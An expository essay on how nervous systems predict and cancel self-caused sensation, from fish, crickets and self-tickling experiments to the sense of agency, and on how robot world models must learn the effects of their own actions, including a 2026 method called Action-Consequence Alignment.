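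Roger Sperry, an American neuropsychologist, independently published a similar result in the same year. He rotated one eye of a fish and covered the other, and the fish swam in circles. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the midbrain that received signals from the rotated eye, but not when he removed the balance organs or several other brain regions. Sperry called the internal signal a "corollary discharge". Researchers often use this term interchangeably with "efference copy", but Fukutomi and Carlson reserve "efference copy" for a signal that subtracts from sensory input, and use "corollary discharge" for any signal from a movement command that affects sensory processing.

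The brain could not usefully subtract a literal copy of a motor command from its sensory input. Hoffmann points out that the command for an eye movement specifies how at least three pairs of muscles should contract, whereas the retina registers a pattern of light, so the brain has to translate the command into the image shift it should cause. Jékely and colleagues note that the timing can also differ. When a fish stops beating its tail, it keeps gliding, so water still flows past the flow sensors along its body after the command has ended. In zebrafish, the signal that dampens these sensors can last into the glide.

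### A missing prediction and a retrained one

*False perception of motion in a patient who cannot compensate for eye movements* (Haarmeier et al., 1997) describes vision without the subtraction. The patient had damage on both sides of the brain to visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex. When his eyes followed a moving target, he saw the stationary world move as fast as his eyes did, so his $p$ in the formula was zero. The case links the deficit to a region of the brain, but the damage was too extensive to show exactly where the comparison takes place.

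The man also had chronic, disabling dizziness, which suggested that a milder fault might explain dizziness in patients whose doctors can find no cause. Pomper, Gebert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Chronic Idiopathic Dizziness Reflect an Impairment of Sensory Predictions of Self-Motion?*, tested this in 15 patients and a group of healthy people. Participants followed a dot moving at 12 degrees per second while a background of other dots appeared for a fifth of a second, and reported which way the background moved. The researchers varied its speed until each participant was equally likely to answer "left" or "right", which means that the background looked still. They then calculated the gain of the prediction:

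$$\text{gain}=\frac{v_{\text{eye}}-v_{\text{background}}}{v_{\text{eye}}}.$$

If the background has to move with the eyes at 1.2 degrees per second to look still, the gain is 0.9, meaning the brain predicts 90% of the image shift. A gain of 0 would match Haarmeier's patient. The dizzy patients and the healthy group had the same slightly low gain, so the experiment did not support the proposed explanation.

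The prediction also changes with experience. In *Robust generalization of tuning to self-induced sensation*, Ovsepian, Souto and Schütz (2025) had 30 people follow with their eyes a dot moving at 8.5 degrees per second. In 70% of the trials, the background moved at 5 degrees per second, either in the same direction as the eyes or in the opposite direction. The other trials measured the speed at which the background looked still.

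| Speed of the eyes (degrees per second) | Before training | After backgrounds that moved with the eyes | After backgrounds that moved against the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | −0.07 | 1.09 | −1.62 |
| 8.5 (the trained speed) | 0.12 | 1.81 | −1.81 |
| 11.5 | 0.37 | 2.75 | −1.66 |

At the trained eye speed, the background speed that looked still had shifted by a little over a third of the background speed people had seen in training. The training also affected perception at other eye speeds. The shift grew with eye speed after training with backgrounds that moved with the eyes, as if the brain had lowered the gain, but was about the same at every eye speed after training with backgrounds that moved against the eyes.

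This learning depends on the assumption that the surroundings are still. If a room seems to slide by one degree, either the room moved or the prediction was wrong by one degree. Whole rooms seldom move, so an error that recurs with every eye movement probably comes from the prediction. In the experiment the assumption was false because the background was moving, and people came to see a moving background as still.

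Other results fit exact subtraction less well. D'Angelo, Tiruveedhula and colleagues (2024), in *A paradoxical misperception of relative motion*, investigated images that slide in the direction a still scene would during an eye movement, but unnaturally far. Subtraction should leave the excess visible, yet under some conditions the images look still. The brain may therefore treat a range of movements in the expected direction as caused by the eye movement. Koerfer, Watson and Lappe (2024), in *Inability to pursue nonrigid motion produces instability of spatial perception*, describe the opposite error, in which people see a jump that didn't happen. People watched a pattern that changed shape as it moved. They perceived its motion correctly while holding their gaze still, but couldn't follow it smoothly. When they made quick eye movements to catch up, the pattern seemed to jump each time, even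 though their eyes landed in the right place.

### Signals that come before the movement

A neuron may respond differently during a movement because it receives an efference copy of the motor command or because it receives sensory feedback from muscles and joints. Fukutomi and Carlson describe crayfish neurons that stopped responding to moving objects both when the animal moved its eyes and when an experimenter moved the animal's eyes. Sensory feedback could explain both results. To separate the command from the feedback, researchers can prevent the movement and record from the nerves that would have produced it. In restrained crickets, a neuron that responds to air currents received an inhibitory signal whenever the leg nerve fired in bursts, even though no leg moved.

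Timing can also separate the two, since feedback can't arrive before a movement begins. Duhamel, Colby and Goldberg (1992) recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys, an area towards the back of the brain. Each neuron responds to light in one part of the visual field, its receptive field, which moves with the eyes. For some neurons, the receptive field shifted to its new location shortly before the eyes moved. For example, if a neuron responds to light 5 degrees to the right of where a monkey is looking, and the monkey is about to turn its eyes 10 degrees to the right, the neuron would begin responding to light 15 degrees to the right of the monkey's current gaze.

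Nearly all the neurons also responded when an eye movement brought their receptive field to a place where a light had flashed earlier. The brain evidently uses the coming movement to update its record of where things are. This differs from subtracting motion, although both require predicting how the movement will change the image.

### Why self-tickling fails

With touch, experimenters can easily disturb the prediction without changing the movement. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) had people move the arm of one robot with their left hand while a second robot reproduced the movement as a stroke on their right palm. People rated these strokes as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than strokes they had not produced. The researchers then delayed the second robot or made it stroke in a different direction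 from the left hand's movement. The strokes tickled more as the delay or the change of direction increased.

Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith tested delays of 0, 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds between the movement and the touch, and report in *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* that the tickling increased between 0 and 200. In *Central cancellation of self-produced tickle sensation* (1998), they point out that the left hand made the same movement at every delay. A general dulling of touch during movement therefore can't explain the result.

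Blakemore and colleagues propose that a self-made stroke tickles in proportion to the error in the brain's prediction. That error can't be a simple difference between the stroke's expected and actual positions. If a hand moves back and forth twice a second, as in the 1998 study, a 100-millisecond delay makes that difference swing 1.18 times as far as the stroke itself, so the stroke would feel stronger than a touch that wasn't dampened at all. Yet *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* reports only that a 100-millisecond delay weakens the dampening. People can also quickly learn to expect a delay, as the title indicates, much as they adjust to a moving background.

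### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

If the brain learns its predictions from experience, it may need to link its own commands to the changes that follow them. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this in 1963 with pairs of kittens raised in the dark, except for a few hours a day inside a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, and the other rode in a gondola connected to it by a bar, so both saw much the same stripes go past.

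Afterwards, the kittens that had walked reached out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The kittens carried in the gondola did neither at first, but they caught up after about two days of moving freely in the light. This quick recovery makes it unlikely that the gondola had damaged their eyesight. They had received the same kind of visual input as the walking kittens, but had few walking commands to match it with.

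The walkers also had the advantages of practice at moving under visual guidance and more reason to pay attention to the stripes. Held and Hein tested whether kittens could guide their movements by sight, not whether the world looked still to them. Their experiment supports learning from self-produced movement in general more strongly than it supports the subtraction of reafference.

### Reafference that an agent needs

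Cancelling all reafference would defeat the purpose of active perception. A shopper squeezes a pear to feel how it responds, and almost everything the fingers feel is reafference. Suppose the brain predicts that the skin will give by 4 mm, as an average pear's would, but it gives by 7 mm. The extra 3 mm is due to the pear's ripeness, not to something else pushing it. A difference between prediction and sensation can come from an outside event, a poor prediction of the agent's own movement, or a property of the object being explored, and the agent has to work out which.

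African electric fish tell self-caused change from outside change by treating the same signal differently in separate sensory pathways. Fukutomi and Carlson describe how these fish produce brief electric pulses, both to communicate and to sense nearby objects from how they distort the pulses.

| What the fish is doing | Role of its own pulse | Effect of the movement command on sensing |
|---|---|---|
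| Receiving pulses from other fish | Noise | Blocks the response to its own pulse |
| Sensing objects with its own pulse | Signal | Enhances the response |
| Detecting the weak electric fields of other animals | Noise | Cancels the predicted response with a "negative image" |

Only the last of these is subtraction. The brain uses the command to mark when the fish's own pulse occurs, and how it uses that timing depends on what the fish needs to sense.

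Clare Press, Peter Kok and Daniel Yon noted in 2020 that research on action generally holds that the brain dampens what it predicts, while much research on perception finds that people see expected things more readily or more clearly. They proposed that the brain initially favours what it expects, which helps when the senses are noisy, and then strengthens input surprising enough to require a change of belief. If so, prediction does not always weaken a sensation. Ratings of a single stroke can't easily test the proposal, because they do not separate early processing from late.

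### The sense of agency

When people move a hand or switch on a light, they usually feel that they caused it. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency. According to the comparator model, it arises when the sensed result of an action matches the predicted one, and a mismatch makes the result seem to have an outside cause. The experiments on touch partly fit this model, since people tend to attribute a delayed touch to an outside cause.

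*An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (Hila, 2025) describes two objections by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik. Some patients with damage to the parietal lobe can't detect mismatches between their movements and what they see, yet they feel as much in control as before. People who have lost sensation from their limbs report a disturbed sense of agency even when the result matches the prediction.

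The patients with parietal damage are weaker evidence against the comparator model than they seem. If their brains fail to register mismatches, every result may count as a match, and the model would predict that they still feel in control. The patients without sensation are a more serious problem for the model, because they seem to have a match without the normal feeling of control. A defender could reply that these patients have a match only in vision, and that the feeling also requires a match in the sensations from the limb.

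Synofzik concludes that the brain weighs several cues, so a match between predicted and actual results is neither sufficient nor necessary for the sense of agency. Hila agrees that a match is not sufficient but considers it necessary. Hila also objects that the model covers only the moments around a movement, but people can feel in control of a project that lasts for months. Someone who scrolls through videos all evening gets the result they predicted from each swipe, but may not feel that they are doing what they want.

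Discover's *Why We Can't Tickle Ourselves* describes a body-swap experiment in which participants wore goggles that showed them the experimenter's view, so that their own hand felt as if it belonged to the experimenter. Either person could move a rod that brushed both their palms with foam. When participants moved it themselves, it felt as if somebody else was doing it, but it still didn't tickle. The brain can evidently use a movement command to dampen a touch even when the person attributes the movement to someone else.

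### Whether nervous systems evolved for this

Every animal that both moves and senses causes some of its own sensations, which are called reafference. Jékely and colleagues argue that much early sensing responded to the animal's own actions, and that animals used reafference long before they evolved circuits to predict it.

Sponges have no nervous system, but they pump water through their bodies and appear to sense the flow. If waste clogs the canals and the flow drops, the sponge contracts and expels the waste. The sponge does not need to cancel the sensation of its own pumping, because a change in that sensation reveals the blockage. A tilted jellyfish can right itself in the same way whether its own swimming or a wave tilted it.

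The shape of the body can also serve the same purpose as an efference copy. The swimming larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* has flow sensors at the very front of its head. Some sit where the flow from its own swimming drops to zero, so they should respond mainly to outside currents. An engineer could do something similar by mounting a microphone where the noise from a robot's motors is weakest.

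Corollary discharge is widespread among bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side, such as worms, insects and vertebrates. Researchers have not found it in animals outside that group, such as sponges and jellyfish. Jékely and colleagues suggest that an animal with only a few routine movements may not need it, because the effects of those movements hardly vary. As animals evolved a wider range of movements, the same sensation could have more causes, and keeping track of the current motor command became more useful.

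The evidence is indirect, since no living sponge or jellyfish is a copy of an early animal, and researchers may have missed the circuits. If jellyfish do have them, Jékely and colleagues expect them to be near the most advanced sense organs, such as the gravity sensors or the eyes of box jellyfish. Researchers could test the idea by recording near those organs while preventing the animal from swimming, a method similar to the one used with crickets.

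## What a learned world model must predict about sensory change

A robot that learns its own world model, like an animal with many kinds of movement, must keep track of how its actions change its sensory input. Little and Sommer point out that any learner in a perception-action loop must do this, or it will attribute changes to the wrong causes. Infants have to learn this too, partly by grasping things and bringing them into view.

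In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned everything he saw upside down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception*, the scene at first seemed to swing whenever he moved his head. His brain was probably still predicting the effects of head movements for normal vision, so it mistook part of the change in what he saw for movement in the world.

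A robot that can't predict how its own movements change its camera image will make an error every time it turns its head. For example, if a robot in a still room turns its camera 10 degrees left or right at random, but its world model never receives the command, the model's best prediction of the image's shift is the average, zero. Its squared error is therefore 100 at every turn, however long it trains. If the robot is rewarded for prediction error, it will keep turning its camera, just as it would keep watching a TV that shows random noise. An ensemble has the opposite problem, because its networks soon all predict zero, and their agreement wrongly suggests that they have learned the effect of turning.

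Expected information gain also can't help the robot choose between actions, because a model that ignores the action predicts the same observations for every action and so gives every action the same score. The robot also learns less about the world. Suppose a ball is equally likely to stay still or roll 10 degrees to the right, and the camera is equally likely to stay still or turn 10 degrees to the right. If the ball's image doesn't shift, either both moved or neither did. A robot that knows its own command can always tell whether the ball rolled, and gains 1 bit. Without the command, it can tell only when the image shifts, which happens half the time, so it gains 0.5 bits on average.

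### Five sources of change

A world model has to separate at least five sources of sensory change. The table gives a test for each, using the example of a robot looking at a mug.

| Source of change | Test | What the model should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Move the camera sideways and back | Near things shift more than far ones, and the first image returns |
| Hidden objects | Slide a board in front of the mug, wait, and remove it | The mug reappears where it was |
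| Contact | Close the gripper just short of the mug, then on it | The mug stays put the first time and resists the second |
| Things that move by themselves | Send no commands while a toy train goes round | The train keeps moving |
| Sensor noise and delay | Keep still, then make one short turn | A slight flicker at first, then a shift that starts a fixed time after the command |

Contact is hard to learn because two commands that differ by a few millimetres can have completely different results, whereas neural networks tend to give similar predictions for similar inputs. Hidden objects are another difficulty. If a model loses track of a mug when it is covered, it will not predict that the mug will reappear when uncovered, so a robot that seeks surprising observations could repeatedly cover and uncover it.

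A sensor delay can make a good prediction look wrong. If a camera turns at 50 degrees per second and its images arrive a tenth of a second late, the image lags 5 degrees behind the prediction. A model that doesn't account for the delay will treat those 5 degrees as movement in the room.

### Sensorimotor contingencies

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, use the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for the rules by which movements change what an agent senses. They imagine engineers exploring the wreck of the Titanic with a remote-controlled vessel after a sea monster has mixed up its cables, so that the screens no longer make sense and the levers do the wrong things. The engineers can recover by trying each control and watching how the readings change. O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position, because nothing in a nerve signal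 marks it as coming from an eye or an ear.

In their view, the senses are distinguished by the rules for how sensory input changes with movement. The image on the retina shifts and distorts when the eyes turn, expands when the body moves forward, and goes blank in a blink. Eye movements and blinks don't affect sounds, but turning the head changes the difference in timing between the two ears. Other rules depend on the object. Walking round a mug hides some parts and reveals others, while a hand can close round most of it at once. One patient who gained sight after being born blind was surprised by how drastically a round coin appeared to change shape when turned.

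Some rules about sensory change hold however the sensors are wired. If the eye moves along a very long straight line, every receptor that was on the line's image stays on it, so the signal doesn't change, even if the optic nerve is scrambled. An agent could therefore detect that a line is straight by noticing that the signal stays the same as its eye moves along it, without knowing how the eye is built.

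### Working out the dimension of space

In *Is There Something Out There?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) turned this idea into a procedure. They showed that a simulated organism with arbitrary wiring could find the number of dimensions of the space around it using only its commands and sensor readings.

The procedure searches for body movements whose effects on the sensors could be cancelled by movements of the world. If a head moves 1 cm to the left, its sensor readings change just as if everything else had moved 1 cm to the right, so moving everything else 1 cm to the left would cancel the change. No movement of the world can cancel the effect of closing an eyelid, and the body cannot move in a way that cancels the movement of a single lamp.

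*Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, a companion paper by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, tested a more robust version of the algorithm on a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers, surrounded by nine lights. The algorithm received 300 numbers, random mixtures of 90 sensor signals, and sent out 300 more to control the head. It had no information about what any of the numbers meant.

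With the lights still, the rat's own movements could change the readings in 14 independent ways. With the rat still, movements of the lights could change them in 27 ways, three for each light. If the two sets had nothing in common, together they would give 41. The algorithm found only 35, so the overlap was

$$14+27-35=6.$$

A rigid object in three-dimensional space can move in six independent ways, since it can shift along three axes and rotate around each of them. In $n$ dimensions the number is $n(n+1)/2$, which gives 3 in two dimensions and 10 in four.

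The setup made the algorithm's task easier. The lights stayed still in the first stage and the rat stayed still in the second, so the algorithm never had to distinguish changes caused by the rat's own movement from changes caused by the lights. The readings also followed the commands without any delay. A robot in a busy kitchen has neither advantage, so the result shows more about what information sensorimotor data contain than about how easily a robot could extract it.

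### Whether seeing consists of knowing the rules

O'Regan and Noë also make the stronger claim that the experience of seeing consists in mastering these rules, not in having a picture of the world in the brain. In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) compares perceiving to the way a blind person explores a cluttered space by tapping.

The main objection is that action may cause changes in perception without being part of it. In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, Prinz (2006) notes that watching a speaker's lips can change the sound people hear, yet nobody concludes that hearing is partly visual. The philosophers Ned Block and Kenneth Aizawa have raised the same objection, according to an abstract in the Diversity Reading List.

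Inverting lenses are an important test case because people who put them on have wrong expectations about how their movements will change the image. On Noë's view, they should go through a period of "experiential blindness". Prinz replies that they never report being blind. When they stand still, they see normally except that the image is inverted, and if they throw something in the wrong direction, they see the error and correct the next throw. After practice they reach in the right direction, but Prinz doubts that the image itself turns back. People who comb their hair in front of a mirror also learn to move correctly, but their reflection still looks as if it is in front of them. Stratton's diary is harder to reconcile with Prinz's doubt, because towards the end of his experiment he often described the scene as the right way up.

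Noë also cites a device that turns camera images into patterns of electrical pulses on the skin. Blind people learn to use it to recognise shapes and avoid obstacles, which he takes as evidence that touch becomes like vision when it follows the same rules. Prinz answers that a device can inform people about objects without making them see, just as a smoke alarm alerts people to smoke without making them smell it.

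*Vision, Action, and Make-Perceive* (Briscoe, 2008) adds that the theory confuses an object's apparent shape with the outline it projects. A tilted coin projects an ellipse but can still look like a round coin at an angle. *Pushing the accelerator on enactive perception* (Barandiaran, 2012) defends the theory with a simulation meant to show that perception and action can be coordinated in richer ways than Prinz's distinction allows.

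A robot builder doesn't have to settle this dispute, because Prinz accepts that movements change what an agent senses, and that is enough to make a world model's predictions depend on the agent's commands.

### Good predictions that ignore the action

Training a network to predict the next image doesn't guarantee that it will use the motor command. If a robot's recordings show it driving straight ahead 95% of the time, a model that always predicts a slightly closer view of the same corridor will be right 95% of the time without using the command. But when a planner uses that model to compare a left turn with a right turn, the model will predict the same view for both.

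*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this gap between predicting and planning. In the models it uses, an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a predictor estimates the code that will follow an action. To plan, the computer tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted final code is closest to the code of a goal image.

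If such a model is trained only to predict, it can reach zero prediction error by giving every image the same code, which is useless. In the study, planning with a model trained this way was about as good as acting at random. With a jointed arm, it reached 11% of goals, compared with 14% for random actions. In a block-pushing task, it reached 2%, compared with 3% for random actions.

Wang and colleagues therefore started from two models that avoid this collapse. LeWM spreads the codes out in a bell curve, and SMWM trains another network to infer the action taken between two successive codes.

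### A test modelled on self-tickling

In the self-tickling experiments, touch became harder to predict when researchers disturbed its link with the movement that produced it. Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in world models. They took a recorded action with the images before and after it, and slightly changed only the action. If a model has learned what actions do, a wrong action should make the second image harder to predict.

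Changing the command often made the recorded outcome easier to predict. For example, suppose an arm moves exactly as far as commanded, but the model underestimates every movement by a tenth. In the recording, a command of 10 cm moved the arm 10 cm. The model predicts 9 cm for that command, a squared error of 1. For a command of 11 cm it predicts 9.9 cm, which differs from the recorded 10 cm by a squared error of only 0.01. A planner using this model to move the arm 10 cm will therefore choose a command of about 11 cm and overshoot.

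The researchers tested both models on 10,000 recorded steps in each of four simulated environments. Wrong actions with lower errors became less common as the change in the action grew, but in several cases they were still frequent at the largest change tested. The researchers then ran 1,000 of these actions for each setting in the simulator. On average, the results differed from the recorded outcome, and the difference grew with the change in the action.

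Part of this was bound to happen, because when a prediction is imperfect, some small change to the action will usually bring the prediction closer to the recorded result. The recorded action reproduces that result exactly in the simulator, so no other action can do better there. Wang and colleagues accept that ordinary prediction errors could explain the effect for small changes. The errors still matter because a planner will exploit them whatever their cause.

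### Action-Consequence Alignment

The proposed remedy, Action-Consequence Alignment, makes these mistakes part of the training. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the codes before and after a recorded action $a$, and let $P$ be the predictor. The prediction error for any candidate action $b$ is

$$E(b)=\lVert P(z,b)-z'\rVert^2.$$

The method finds the direction in which a change to the recorded action would reduce this error fastest and takes one step of length $\rho$ in that direction, which gives a misleading action $\hat a$. Over a batch of $B$ recorded steps, the penalty is

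$$L_{\text{ACA}}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[E(a_i)-E(\hat a_i)\big]\right).$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty, the ordinary prediction error and the term that prevents collapse. In the arm example, a 1 cm step leads to the 11 cm command, and that recording contributes $1-0.01=0.99$ to the average. If the model learns the correct distance, the contribution is no longer positive.

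The penalty is zero when two actions have equal errors, because different actions can have the same result, such as pushing a wall gently or hard. But a model that ignores the action gives every action the same error, so its penalty is always zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and use the penalty only alongside the other training terms. SMWM's extra network helps because it forces the codes to contain information about the action.

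The table gives the percentage of goals reached.

| Test | LeWM | LeWM with the penalty | SMWM | SMWM with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 94.0 | 94.2 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
| TwoRoom, strict | 73.8 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 95.8 |
| Reacher (jointed arm) | 67.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 71.4 |
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 81.0 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 59.0 | 65.0 | 82.2 | 85.6 |
| Cube, strict | 30.8 | 34.0 | 66.2 | 72.4 |

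In the strict TwoRoom test, the agent has to get from one room to the other through a doorway without touching the walls. The rise from 82.0% to 95.8% is the largest in the table, and none of the others exceeds 6.2 points. When the agent had to carry out a single plan without correcting it on the way, SMWM's success rate rose even more, from 25.8% to 67.2%.

The smaller gains are less certain. Wang and colleagues repeated the planning five times with each model, and the results typically varied by 1 to 4 points, but they did not report repeating the training. They also chose the penalty's two settings separately for each test, from 12 combinations, but used the published settings for the original models.

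Another experiment supports searching for misleading actions rather than picking neighbours at random. With 5% of the training data, SMWM reached 24.0% of goals in the strict cube test. Comparing the recorded action with a random neighbour raised this to 25.6%, and comparing it with the misleading neighbour raised it to 36.4%.

All the tests were simulations, and the models predicted from one image at a time. The study therefore covers the effects of contact, but not whether a model would retain information about a hidden mug or account for a delay.

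### Given data and self-chosen data

Wang and colleagues' models learned from recordings of scripted movements, expert demonstrations and another trained agent. Researchers disagree about how much a world model can learn from data that somebody else chose.

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues argued in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (July 2026) that people learn in the opposite order from most current robot models. People first build a world model by acting and later attach words to it, so a child has handled breakable things before learning the word "fragile". Robot models usually start with text and images that people selected, and act only late and briefly in training. But Pezzulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether passive training, without self-chosen action, will reach a fundamental limit, and think both routes might lead to similar representations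 of some things, such as space. They also note that some of the brain's activity for mapping space appears before an animal has explored anywhere, so animals don't learn everything by acting.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026) take a firmer position in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a system that has watched many traffic lights may predict the sequence of colours accurately without knowing how to trigger a crossing signal or what to do when a light breaks down.

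V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, and its successors are evidence for the other side. They learn mostly from passive video and need little robot data before a robot can plan with them. Once a model has learned how scenes usually change, it needs robot data mainly to learn what the commands do. Wang and colleagues also cite a method that infers the actions missing from ordinary video. It learns a code for what changed between two frames, then links those codes to a robot's controls.

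Methods that learn from video must fill two gaps. Video doesn't include the motor commands, so a model can't use them to separate the camera's movement from the scene's. It also shows only what people chose to do. For example, people carry full cups slowly, so the video may contain very few examples of what happens when a full cup moves fast. A robot that varied its speed at random would soon collect them, even if it wasn't choosing actions for the information they yield.

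Some evidence suggests that, in people, making the movement oneself matters. Richard Held and his colleagues had participants watch their own hand through prisms that shifted the view sideways. Participants adapted when they moved the hand themselves, but not when the experimenters moved it at the same rate, even though what they saw was the same overall. The participants were correcting a model they already had, so the result doesn't show that they needed to move themselves to build it.

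The closest comparison for artificial agents is *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, November 2026), in which agents explored with 24 different intrinsic rewards and built world models from what they found. A new controller then practised a task inside each model before trying it in the actual environment. On 25 simulated control tasks, many of these controllers did as well as an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best controller reached only 51% of such an agent's performance, and many rewards that had beaten random exploration in the control tasks no longer did.

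Curiosity rewards, such as prediction error and ensemble disagreement, did best overall, and more elaborate estimates of information gain didn't improve on them. Across nine settings, the average gain was 19.8% with simple disagreement and 10.7% with Conditional Information Gain, a reward designed to avoid counting the same information twice.

After exploring Craftax for 5 million steps and practising the task for 500,000, the best agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that had only practised. The practice-only agent would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. Exploration therefore took more steps than it saved on one task, and would reduce the total number of steps only if at least two similar tasks used the same model.

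Wang and colleagues compared two ways of adding data to a model trained on 5% of the recordings. In one, the agent tried out the misleading actions that the model had rated too highly, and in the other, it made random changes of the same size from the same starting points. The model learned more from the misleading actions, with both the jointed arm and the cube. However, the simulator reset the agent to the exact recorded state each time, and a real robot would have to reach that state itself.

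The two studies narrow the dispute but don't settle it, because neither included a model trained on passive video. Two identical networks trained in the same way on the same images and commands learn the same thing, whoever chose the commands, which can't be assumed of kittens or people. For a network, what matters is whether the data record the commands and cover the actions that would expose its mistakes. A fair test would train one model on passive video and a little robot data, let another choose all its own actions, and compare how well each plans after the same amount of time on the robot.
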